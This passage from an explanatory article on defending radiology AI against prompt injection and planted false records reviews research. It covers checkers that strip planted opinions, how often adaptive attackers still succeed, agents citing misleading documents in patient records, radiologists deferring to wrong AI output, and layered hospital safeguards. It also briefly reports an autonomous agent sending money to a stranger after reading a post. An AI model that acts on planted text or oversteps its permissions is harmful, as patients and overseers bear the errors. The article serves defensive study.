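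4. The software deletes the false note and leaves everything else as it was. MDAgents decides again and recommends zidovudine.

When the researchers removed the first step, the checker treated the false note as part of the evidence, so the note could be used to support its own claims. The expert-consensus passage then succeeded in 33% to 40% of cases instead of 10%.

The defence also protected both teams when they ran on MedGemma, a model with extra medical training. It cut the attack success rate from 54% to 6% in MDAgents and from 45% to 5% in MedAgents. It helped less on MPIB, where the share of harmful answers fell from 27–34% to 12–20%. MPIB's own two defences, a stricter standing instruction and a filter for retrieved documents, changed that share by at most five percentage points and sometimes raised it.

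Attackers who knew how the defence worked succeeded in 3% to 14% of cases, compared with 19% to 52% when there was no defence. An attacker who could see each answer and rewrite the passage up to five times still succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases. A patient using a chatbot would be able to do this, but someone who sends a hospital a false letter rarely would, because the draft report goes to the radiologist rather than the sender.

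### What the check gives up

On records with no planted text, the defence intervened about 1% of the time and changed only 0.2% of correct answers. It did more serious harm when a record contained a helpful opinion. Sakib and colleagues added true notes in the same style as the false ones. On the hardest questions, a true note raised accuracy from 37% to 83% without the defence, but only to 52% with it.

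The checker keeps only opinions it can confirm, so it tends to delete correct advice on questions the model could not have answered by itself. Those are the cases where a hospital most wants a specialist's letter. The researchers suggest giving the checker trusted medical references, which might help it keep some of this advice, but they haven't tested this.

The defence takes observations as given and counts past diagnoses among them, so it would miss both an invented history of melanoma and a falsified blood test. A hospital has to verify both at the source.

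The experiment used exam questions, which are short and contain the findings needed to reach the right answer. Real records run to many notes, with gaps and contradictions. The check costs about $2 per 1,000 exam-length records, but the small model reads every sentence separately, so checking years of a patient's notes would cost much more. The test records were text only, and nobody has tried the method on draft reports where the findings are in a scan.

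### Checks on what an agent writes

Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, based mainly at the Charité hospital in Berlin, used tasks closer to hospital work in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (November 2026). Their agents did three kinds of paperwork in a simulated radiology department: recording whether someone had passed on an urgent finding, preparing notes for a meeting about a cancer patient, and updating the status of follow-up scans.

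Radiologists reviewed and corrected 48 invented cases, all in German. For 43 of them, the team made a second version in which one outside document contained a misleading statement, for a total of 91. Six agents worked through every version under three levels of protection:

91 versions × 6 agents × 3 levels = 1,638 episodes

None of the misleading documents contained instructions to the agent. One was a transfer letter that placed a collapsed lung on the wrong side, and another was an older report that an agent could mistake for the current one. Clinical reviewers had told the team that an outside report could plausibly contain a false statement of fact, but not an order to the software. The results therefore apply to false information, whether or not anyone planted it, and not to injected commands.

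The first level of protection was ordinary access permissions. The second added 11 fixed rules that checked each entry before the agent could save it, for example by confirming that the source it cited existed and was up to date. The third added a language model, Gemma-4-31B, that compared the entry with the documents. A blocked agent received the reason and could retry twice.

High-severity errors, which could have immediate consequences for the patient, occurred in 19.4% of episodes with permissions alone, 16.7% with the rules and 13.2% with the rules and the checker. It is uncertain whether the rules alone reduced this share, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of 6.1 percentage points to a rise of 0.5. There is stronger evidence that the rules and checker together reduced it, with an interval for the drop of 3.0 to 9.5 points. These are averages across the six agents,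 and no single agent's results were precise enough to show an effect.

The choice of agent made a bigger difference. With permissions alone, the share of episodes with a serious error ranged from 7.3% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 27.1% for GLM-5.3. Claude may have had a slight advantage because a related model helped draft the cases.

Without extra protection, the agents' rate of serious errors rose from 14.9% with clean files to 25.0% when the file contained a misleading document. With both safeguards, the rate with a misleading document was 17.4%, close to that of unprotected agents with clean files.

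In one case, a rule caught a potentially misleading entry in the summary of a CT scan. The scan had shown an unexpected clot in a patient's lung arteries, and nobody had recorded telling the treating doctors. GLM-5.3's summary included a different finding from the previous day's chest X-ray report and mentioned a telephone call about it, which might have suggested that the doctors already knew the CT results. The rule blocked the entry because its source belonged to another examination. The agent then removed the statement and asked for someone to report the clot in person.

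With both safeguards, 191 of 595 blocked actions (32%) would have caused an error. The other 404 blocks were needless, about three for every four episodes. One rule, which rejected any type of status claim the designers had not anticipated, produced half of the needless blocks in the rules-only test. The agents revised their blocked entries and finished about as many tasks as before. If a hospital instead sent each blocked entry to a member of staff, the needless blocks would take up staff time, and staff might start approving entries without looking.

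In 41 of the 170 episodes with a justified block, a serious error remained at the end, sometimes because the agent removed only the part that had triggered the block.

Replacing Gemma with a stronger checker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, for two of the agents did not reduce errors. The new checker blocked about half as many actions, but the share of its blocks that were needless did not fall. The agents had mostly read the misleading document and accepted it as true. They had opened it in 83% of the relevant episodes, equally often whether or not an error followed, and they cited it as the source for 58% of the false statements they wrote.

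This probably explains why checking worked so much better for Sakib and colleagues. A checker can use medical knowledge to reject reassurance about a newborn at high risk of HIV, but not to establish which of a patient's lungs collapsed or whether a doctor made a telephone call. It can point out that two documents disagree about such a fact, but someone has to look at the scan or ask the doctor to settle it. The checker may not detect any conflict if only one document mentions the fact.

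The study provides only limited evidence about injected commands. During development, the checker stopped 24 of 25 scripted attempts to carry out orders from a document, but the team had refined the checker's instructions on the same material.

### Radiologists who receive wrong AI output

Unlike a text checker, a radiologist can look at the scan. None of the published experiments described here planted false text and then measured whether radiologists caught the result, but several gave radiologists wrong AI output like that which a successful injection would produce.

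In the newest study, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (October 2026), Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast-imaging cases, described in text, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. For each case, half of the residents saw a sensible estimate and the other half saw one that was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. The residents then chose what to do next, such as a biopsy or a routine follow-up.

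Residents in their first three years chose correctly in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was sensible and 45.3% when it was wrong. For cancers, their accuracy fell from 92% (23 of 25) to 48% (12 of 25). Among residents in their last two years, who had all completed a breast-imaging rotation, accuracy barely changed, from 90.7% with sensible estimates to 89.3% with wrong ones. These senior residents also recognised the wrong estimates, giving them a median trust score of 1 out of 5, while the junior residents gave them 3.

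The experiment had no group without AI, so the drop in the junior residents' performance combines the loss of good advice with the harm from bad advice. Participants saw no images, so the experiment is a poor model of reading a scan but a fairly good model of reviewing a written summary.

Experience protected readers much less in a study with real mammograms. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms alone and, six weeks later, the same ones with a commercial AI product. In the 14 cases where the AI had missed a cancer, the median share of cancers they caught fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze on points in those images slightly less often.

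The AI's false alarms did not harm the readers' accuracy in this way. In the 14 healthy cases the AI wrongly flagged, readers correctly cleared the patient 39% of the time, up from 21% without AI. This supports the view that a planted "normal" result is more dangerous than a planted tumour.

The researchers chose cases that the AI often got wrong, so the figures don't show how often screening readers miss cancers because of AI. The readers also had little experience of working with AI, and the study used only one company's product (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). Readers might become more sceptical with practice, or less so if the product is usually right.

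Filippo Pesapane's team in Milan ran the closest experiment to deliberate tampering. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the researchers secretly altered 30% of an AI's ratings for 200 mammograms, moving each by one category so that it remained plausible. When six breast radiologists saw the altered rating before deciding for themselves, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). The rate was 41.7% for the least experienced and 30.0% for the most experienced.

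These newer results are milder than the best-known earlier one. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggestions from a simulated AI, 12 of which were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The first ten suggestions were always right, which gave the readers a reason to trust the rest. Hospital staff would have a similar reason to trust a model under attack, since it would have been right about most earlier patients.

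There is some evidence that people don't always defer to software. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined how second readers review an earlier opinion. When that opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the opinion came from an AI as if it came from a person. Overall accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%) because it raised more false alarms. If a hospital labels AI drafts clearly, reviewers may therefore check them more closely.

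### What might make reviewers more reliable

Pesapane's team also showed radiologists heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the AI. With the heatmaps, radiologists followed the altered rating in 17.8% of readings, about half as often as without them. But the heatmap session always came last, so practice may explain some of the improvement. A heatmap would also be less useful against a false referral letter, because it marks parts of the image and the error would come from the text.

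Pesapane's later commentary, *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, advises radiologists to form their own opinion before opening the AI's. This is sensible, but the Milan experiment gives it only weak support. Radiologists who read the mammogram before seeing the altered rating still changed to the wrong answer in 33.9% of readings, compared with 36.1% for those who saw the rating first. Writing down the first opinion would at least leave a record of the disagreement for a colleague to examine.

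Telling people that an AI makes mistakes may help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that such warnings reduced how much people adopted a biased AI's errors in a simulated diagnosis task. The diseases and tissue samples were fictitious, so the experiments measured a general tendency rather than radiologists' skill.

Doctors may not learn to distrust a faulty system just by using it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated a series of invented patients whom an AI had wrongly sorted into a group highly sensitive to a drug and a less sensitive group. The physicians saw the result of each treatment, and the two groups responded equally, but they still struggled to learn that the classification was wrong. Radiologists usually get slower and patchier feedback than the physicians in this study did.

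Reviewers are also poor at noticing a fake when they have no reason to expect one. In a study of AI-generated X-rays, only 7 of 17 radiologists realised unprompted that some images were synthetic, according to ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026). Once they knew, they identified 70% to 75% of the images correctly, depending on the program that made them. The fake X-rays were entirely synthetic. A real scan with one altered area might be harder to recognise, although the radiologist could compare it with the patient's earlier scans.

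None of these experiments included a false patient history, which a radiologist often can't check against the scan. They also didn't measure how often radiologists call the referring doctor or ask the patient when an AI draft agrees with the referral letter.

Research reported in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) suggests that doctors who disagree with the software could also be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. If radiologists believe this, some may sign drafts they would otherwise have questioned.

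## How a hospital can build and govern a safer pipeline

A radiologist who fears the consequences of contradicting an AI draft is a weak last defence, so a hospital should try to catch false content before the AI writes the draft. Security specialists usually recommend several safeguards in a row because they assume each will sometimes fail. Benoît Desjardins, who co-wrote the ACR and SIIM white paper, suggests that hospitals assume an attack is already under way, according to Healthcare in Europe.

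As with agents that vote, extra safeguards help only if they fail on different cases. Suppose that two of them each miss 20% of false documents. If their failures are unrelated, 4% of the documents get past both:

0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04

If two safeguards each miss 20% of malicious documents and they miss the same ones, 20% still get through and the second safeguard adds nothing. Two language models that check the same note may miss nearly the same documents. A firewall and a phone call to the referring doctor have much less in common, so their misses should overlap less.

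The table lists nine layers in the order data would reach them. Researchers have tested some of them separately, but nobody appears to have tested the whole set in a working hospital.

| Layer | Failure it addresses | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated, encrypted connections | A stranger sends data, or changes it on the way | False data from an approved sender |
| Separated networks | An intruder on one machine reaches all the others | An intruder on a machine that needs the archive |
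| Quarantine of outside studies | Malware, damaged files and mix-ups enter the archive | A well-formed scan with false content |
| Signatures and provenance | Someone changes a file after its author signed it | Anything that was already false |
| Only the header values a task needs | Irrelevant or hostile header text reaches the model | A false value that the task does need |
| Screening for burned-in text | Writing in the pixels sways the model | Altered anatomy, and writing the software misses |
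| Limited tool permissions | A misled agent takes a harmful action | A wrong answer |
| Human approval | A wrong entry goes straight into the record | An error the reviewer cannot see |
| Logs that allow recall | Nobody can trace the patients affected | Harm that happens before the discovery |

### Connections and networks

A hospital can encrypt DICOM, HL7 v2 and FHIR traffic with TLS, which also protects ordinary websites, and set its archive to refuse any machine without an approved certificate. These measures would have made it much harder for Dameff and colleagues to intercept blood results in 2018, and would stop unknown machines from storing files in a newly installed archive.

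Certificates need to be renewed on time, because an expired one can cut a scanner off from the archive in the middle of a shift. If an older machine can't use certificates, a hospital can put a small gateway in front of it to handle the encryption, but the gateway is another device to maintain.

Dividing the network into segments, the protection that Bland favoured, contains an intruder who gets past other defences. A CT scanner needs to reach the archive and the scheduling system, but not the payroll computer or email. Firewalls between the segments allow only the connections on an approved list. The AI server belongs in its own segment, because the takeover of the MONAI Label server showed that intruders can get in through such software.

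The case for separating machines on the hospital network is based on how past intrusions worked, because no trial has compared hospitals with and without separation. The cost is mostly labour, since staff have to keep a list of which machines need to communicate and update it whenever the hospital buys a new product. A mistake in the list can stop images from arriving.

Governance also needs to cover partners outside the hospital. *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging*, a 2020 overview, cites Ruotsalainen's requirements for remote radiology, which include a common security policy for all partners and contracts between them. A contract can require a small clinic to update its archive, but the hospital has few ways to check that it does.

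### A waiting area for outside studies

A quarantine is storage that the hospital's archive and AI models cannot read. Studies from discs, USB drives and other providers stay there until they pass several checks. Software scans them for malware and can rewrite each file to keep only the image and the fields that a viewer needs, which removes extras such as the hidden program in Picado Ortiz's demonstration. A clerk confirms that the study belongs to the right patient. A simple program can count the slices and look for gaps in their positions, which would catch many of the incomplete scans that misled the models in Avelar's experiment.

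No public study has measured how many malicious files a quarantine stops. A quarantine should work well against malware and mix-ups, because these leave signs that software or a clerk can find, but it does little against a scan in which someone has carefully altered the anatomy.

The main drawback is delay, which could be dangerous for a stroke patient whose images arrive shortly before the ambulance. The hospital can reduce this risk by letting a radiologist open the study in an isolated viewer at once while holding it back from the AI model. This is safe because text that gives orders to a model is unlikely to fool a radiologist.

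### What a signature proves

To sign a DICOM file, software computes a short fingerprint from the parts the signer chooses and encrypts it with the signer's secret key. The recipient computes the fingerprint again and uses the signer's public key to check that the two match. The check fails if anyone has changed a signed pixel or header value. A signature that covers only the pixels doesn't detect a change to the patient's name.

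A valid signature proves that someone with the key signed the data and that it has not changed since, but not that the data is true. If a technologist picks the wrong patient from the worklist, the scanner will put a valid signature on a scan with the wrong name. An intruder who controls the scanner's computer could have it sign an altered image.

Routine hospital work can also break signatures. Staff correct names after a mix-up, replace another hospital's patient number with their own, and compress images to save space. Each of these changes breaks a signature that covers the changed part. If most broken signatures come from routine changes, staff will probably stop investigating them. It is better to keep the signed original untouched, make the change in a copy, and have the person responsible sign a record of it.

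It is unclear how many hospitals use DICOM signatures. The internet scans of 2025 and 2026 did not download images, so they can't show how many were signed. Since the standard makes signatures optional, a hospital that rejected every unsigned study would probably turn away many genuine ones. But as long as it accepts unsigned studies, it can't treat a missing signature as evidence of tampering. Signatures would be much more useful if hospitals that regularly exchange scans agreed to sign them at the scanner and share their public keys.

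Provenance covers more than a signature because it records each step in a file's history. Written records would ideally have provenance for each statement rather than each note, because clinicians copy so much text. This would require changes to the software clinicians write in, and they may resist anything that slows copying.

In Vienna, Renato Cuocolo listed provenance and watermarks among the possible countermeasures. Watermarks are hidden marks that identify an image as original or AI-generated. According to AuntMinnieEurope, they are still easy to remove when the image generator is an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The lack of an AI watermark is therefore no evidence that a scan is real.

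### Passing on fewer header values

The viewers from Novara and London send the model no header, so this protection is feasible. Some tasks need a few header values. To compare two chest CTs, for example, a model may need the dates and slice thickness, but it doesn't need free-text comments.

A conventional program can read the header and copy the required values into fixed slots. It accepts only real dates, plausible numbers for thickness, and body parts that appear on a list. A slot that accepts only a number cannot hold a sentence, or even the single false word that misled models in the tests by Güler and colleagues.

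This layer takes few resources to run, but setting it up takes thought because someone has to decide what each task needs. If the list is too short, the model may miss a detail such as the use of contrast dye and misread the scan. The filter also can't detect a false number that looks plausible, so the software should work out values itself where possible. For example, it can count the slices it received instead of relying on a line that describes the scan as complete.

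Referral letters are harder to reduce to a list of codes. A doctor's reason for ordering a scan may depend on wording that codes cannot capture, so some free text will have to reach the model.

### Screening images for writing

Privacy research is the best guide to what screening can achieve. In *Exploring AI-Based System Design for Pixel-Level Protected Health Information Detection*, Truong, Baltruschat and colleagues (2025) used three programs in sequence to find text in images that could identify a patient. The first located lines of writing, the second converted them into characters, and the third, GPT-4o, decided whether the words were identifying.

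In the first test, the system found 98.1% of the identifying items on 1,000 CT, MRI, X-ray and bone-scan images, each with up to eight artificial labels. The second test used 550 images exported from a DICOM viewer. Most had 10 to 30 pieces of text, and the maximum was 89. The system found 96.1% of the identifying items in these images, and about one in ten of the items it flagged was a false alarm.

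The researchers then told GPT-4o not to count study and image numbers as identifying. The share it found rose to 98.3%, and fewer than 2% of its alarms were false. The definition is reasonable, but they wrote it after seeing the first results and tested it on the same images, so the improvement may be smaller on other images.

Noticing that an image contains identifying text is easier than finding every piece of it. With the revised instructions, the system missed an average of two or three of the 426 affected images, but about 21 of the 1,428 individual items. A hospital that only sets suspicious images aside can expect results closer to the first figure, while the second is more relevant if it wants to cover the text and pass the image on.

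The choice of tools made a large difference. Of the four set-ups, the one in which GPT-4o did all three jobs was the least accurate at flagging images. Presidio, a free Microsoft tool, flagged only 65.6% of the affected images and found 30.2% of the items.

These results do not transfer directly to prompt injection. Truong and colleagues wanted to keep harmless text, in which they included diagnoses and doctors' comments, so even a perfect privacy filter would leave a false diagnosis in the image. The labels were also meant to be readable, whereas Akbasli and colleagues misled models with text that reviewers could not see.

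To protect against injection, the hospital could use the program that locates writing and cover any text that isn't on a short list of expected items, such as left and right markers. The hospital should not let a language model decide what is safe, because the text might mislead that model too. The radiologist would still see the original scan, and only the AI model would receive the covered copy.

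Truong and colleagues point out that covering all the text in an image also removes useful measurements and markers. A model that loses a side marker might report a finding in the wrong lung. Screening also takes time. One of their GPT-4o set-ups averaged 3.2 seconds per image, or 16 minutes for a 300-slice CT if the software handles the slices one by one. They had not optimised the system for speed, and a hospital that skips the GPT-4o step should need less time.

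### Permissions that fall with the source

An agent usually has the same permissions as the person it works for. If a radiologist can search every patient's scans and order new ones, the agent may be able to do both. The simplest protection is to give the agent a narrower set of tools. A drafting agent can have permission to read one patient's file and save one draft, with no access to orders, other patients' records or email.

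These limits also help when there is no hacker. AuntMinnieEurope reports that an autonomous cryptocurrency agent sent a significant sum to a stranger after reading an emotional post about a family medical bill. A spending limit would have capped the loss however the agent interpreted the post. Tight limits are less convenient, since staff have to do by hand whatever the agent is not allowed to do.

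Brendan Kelly's rule goes further, because it changes the limits while the agent is working. When an agent reads something, Kelly said, "its permissions should drop to the level of the author of that information". In set notation, where ∩ means the permissions that both sides share:

agent's permissions = user's permissions ∩ permissions of every author it has read

Suppose a radiologist's agent can search the archive, save drafts and order scans. It then opens a letter from a family doctor outside the hospital, who can do none of these things in the hospital's systems. Under the rule, the agent loses all three abilities. If the letter contains a hidden command to search for other patients, the agent can't carry it out. This guards against the danger the NCSC describes as a confusable deputy, where an outsider gets the hospital's agent to act on their behalf.

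The objection to the rule is that clinical work depends on outside data. MedicalExpo e-Magazine applies the rule to a triage system that reads information from an outside general practitioner. Such a system would lose most of its permissions as soon as it opened the referral, which it needs to do its job. Similarly, the radiologist's agent could not save its draft after reading why the patient needed a scan. Kenneth Biba described a similar rule for conventional computers in the 1970s, and it has the same drawback that permissions only fall.

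A hospital could soften the rule by removing only the agent's more dangerous abilities, such as placing orders or opening other patients' files, while still letting it save a draft for review. It could let a radiologist restore one ability for a single action. The developer could also divide the work between two models. A model without tools would read the letter and fill in a form with fixed choices, and a second model with tools would receive only the form. An injected command could then not reach the second model directly, but a false "yes" next to "previous cancer" still could.

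The softened versions seem more practical than the strict rule, but the accounts of Kelly's talk describe no test of any version on a hospital agent. Every version also depends on knowing who wrote each passage. If a hospital doctor pastes a paragraph from an outside letter into a progress note, the agent may treat it as the doctor's own words and keep its permissions.

### Approval, logs and recall

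The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence* advises against communicating AI output or storing it permanently until a qualified physician has made it part of the normal report. This would rule out the common arrangement in which an AI tool writes findings directly into the archive, where another model may later read them. Approval takes staff time, so AI drafts save less time.

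Reviewers often accept wrong AI output, so the approval screen should help them check it. For example, it could mark "history of melanoma" as coming only from an outside letter and link to the sentence. It could also require separate approval before each order or change to the record, instead of one click for everything. Nobody has tested whether source labels like these help radiologists catch planted text.

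A hospital needs logs for the cases that everyone misses. If it later learns that a letter was false, it needs to find every draft, report and order that relied on that letter. To do that, it has to keep the exact text and images the model received, the sequence in which they arrived, the model's version and answer, and the radiologist's changes. Avelar's test showed that the sequence matters. The Novara viewer already keeps the records a hospital would need for images.

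The practice parameter recommends auditable logs of the data that AI software accesses, and records of when physicians accept, reject or override its output. These are useful but may not be enough for a recall, because an access log might show that an agent opened a letter but not which passages the agent passed to the model. The parameter also recommends that each practice decide who can take an AI product offline, which would save time in an investigation.

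Many products run on a vendor's computers, so the vendor may hold the most important logs. Desjardins advises hospitals to sign contracts that give them access to these logs and require the vendor to report breaches, according to Healthcare in Europe. The logs also contain patient data, so they need protection too. The hospital should store them where an intruder in the archive can't alter them.

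Recall is slow even with good logs. James Whitfill, who co-wrote the white paper, said that after a major cyberattack the forensic work alone may take at least a week. Teams work backwards through backups to find a point before the attack began, and staff then have to reconcile images with reports. Tampering might require similar work, and the hospital can't undo a treatment a patient has already received.

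### An outside chest CT in the defended design

The hypothetical 63-year-old with a cough brings a disc containing a chest CT taken at another hospital two years earlier. Someone has added a misleading label to the images, and the accompanying letter wrongly reports a past melanoma.

A clerk loads the disc on a computer that has no direct connection to the archive. The software finds no malware, rewrites the files and confirms that no slices are missing. The clerk matches the patient's name and date of birth and adds the local patient number, and the system records the change. The scan has no signature, so the software marks it as an unsigned outside study. It then sends the study to the archive over an authenticated connection. This connection identifies the computer that sent the files, but it doesn't show whether the other hospital's scan is genuine.

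Before the drafting agent receives anything, a program copies the scan date and slice thickness from the header. The text detector finds the label, covers it in the agent's copy and alerts the radiologist, who can still see the original. If the detector missed the label on a few slices, the agent would still receive those slices with the label uncovered.

After the agent reads the letter, it can no longer place orders or open other patients' files, but it can still compare the two scans and save a draft. The draft reports that a nodule has grown and, because of the letter, suggests it could be a melanoma metastasis.

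The radiologist can check the nodule directly because it is visible on both scans, but the scans can't show whether the patient ever had melanoma. The approval screen lists the letter as the only source for that claim, so the radiologist asks the patient, who has never had the disease, then deletes the claim and signs the report. On a busier day, the radiologist might have skipped the question, and the false history would have gone into the report even though all the technical layers worked as designed.

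A change to the nodule itself would be harder to catch. If someone had removed it from the older scan before making the disc, the nodule would look new, and nothing in the new hospital's system would reveal the change. The best check would be to request another copy directly from the first hospital. If that hospital discovered the tampering a month later, staff could use the logs to find the signed report and any treatment based on it.

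### Current guidelines and law

The ACR and SIIM cybersecurity white paper from August 2025 guides radiology departments in the United States. It replaces a 2019 practice parameter, according to AuntMinnie's *White paper endorsed by ACR, SIIM stresses cybersecurity*. For AI and cloud services, it advises using encryption, checking that vendors comply with security rules, and monitoring for adversarial threats, according to Radiology Business' *5 takeaways from new ACR, Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine*. The term "adversarial threats" can include prompt injection.

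The other is the practice parameter on imaging AI, which the American College of Radiology approved at its 2026 annual meeting. It recommends encrypting data in transit and in storage, and restricting access to approved networks, devices and users. It also recommends extra oversight of generative AI that the FDA does not regulate. It does not mention prompt injection, and its security advice would keep many intruders out but does not address false content from an approved source. The college describes such parameters as educational, not as a legal standard of care, though this one says practices and their physicians are responsible for the care they give with AI.

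The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), a February update of a June 2025 document, is the current US guidance for manufacturers. It covers security design, labelling and the evidence companies should submit before they sell a device. The FDA's summary of the guidance does not mention prompt injection. NSF's *FDA Updates Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026) says the update added no new technical requirements. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) notes that the recommendations are not binding. The 2022 law that requires security plans for connected devices is binding.

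In January 2025 the FDA also issued draft guidance that covers the security risks of AI-enabled devices, according to National Law Review's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* (2025). But MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Device guidance may therefore offer little protection to a hospital that already uses a general-purpose model to draft reports.

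In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it says is not even draft guidance. The law firm Covington's summary, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), does not mention prompt injection, but it describes a proposal to judge risk by what the software does and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. An agent that acts by itself would usually be rated riskier than a tool that only gives information, which fits the case for giving agents tighter permissions.

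The paper would also make the device manufacturer responsible for evaluating the finished product, even if another company supplies the model. The FDA asked how manufacturers could detect and respond to changes in that model. An update might make a product more vulnerable to prompt injection without lowering its accuracy on ordinary scans. Covington expects formal policy could take months or years.

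US healthcare organisations must also follow HIPAA, the federal law on health data. Its Security Rule requires safeguards against improper alteration of electronic records, but it lets organisations use an alternative to encryption if they document why encryption is not reasonable for them. The rule dates from 2003 and does not mention prompt injection.

A January 2025 proposal to modify the HIPAA Security Rule would strengthen the requirements for encryption and multi-factor authentication, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*. The government has moved the expected date of the final version from May 2026 to July 2027 and now lists it under "long term actions" (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Until then, the existing rule applies (Clark Hill, *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda*, 2026). A separate rule,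 described in Hughes's *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps* (2026), covers privacy and patients' access to their records and does not finalize the security update.

Makers of record software have objected to parts of the security proposal. The EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) complains that the proposal would require encryption to meet "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any. The wording could keep the rule current as encryption improves, but a hospital might not know whether its older equipment complies.

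The EU's AI Act comes closest to imposing a legal duty to resist prompt injection. It does not use that term, but Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against inputs designed to make a model err. That wording could well cover text planted in a scan or letter, but would be harder to apply to an honest mistake that a doctor copied from an old note.

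The EU has postponed these duties until December 2, 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including many medical devices.
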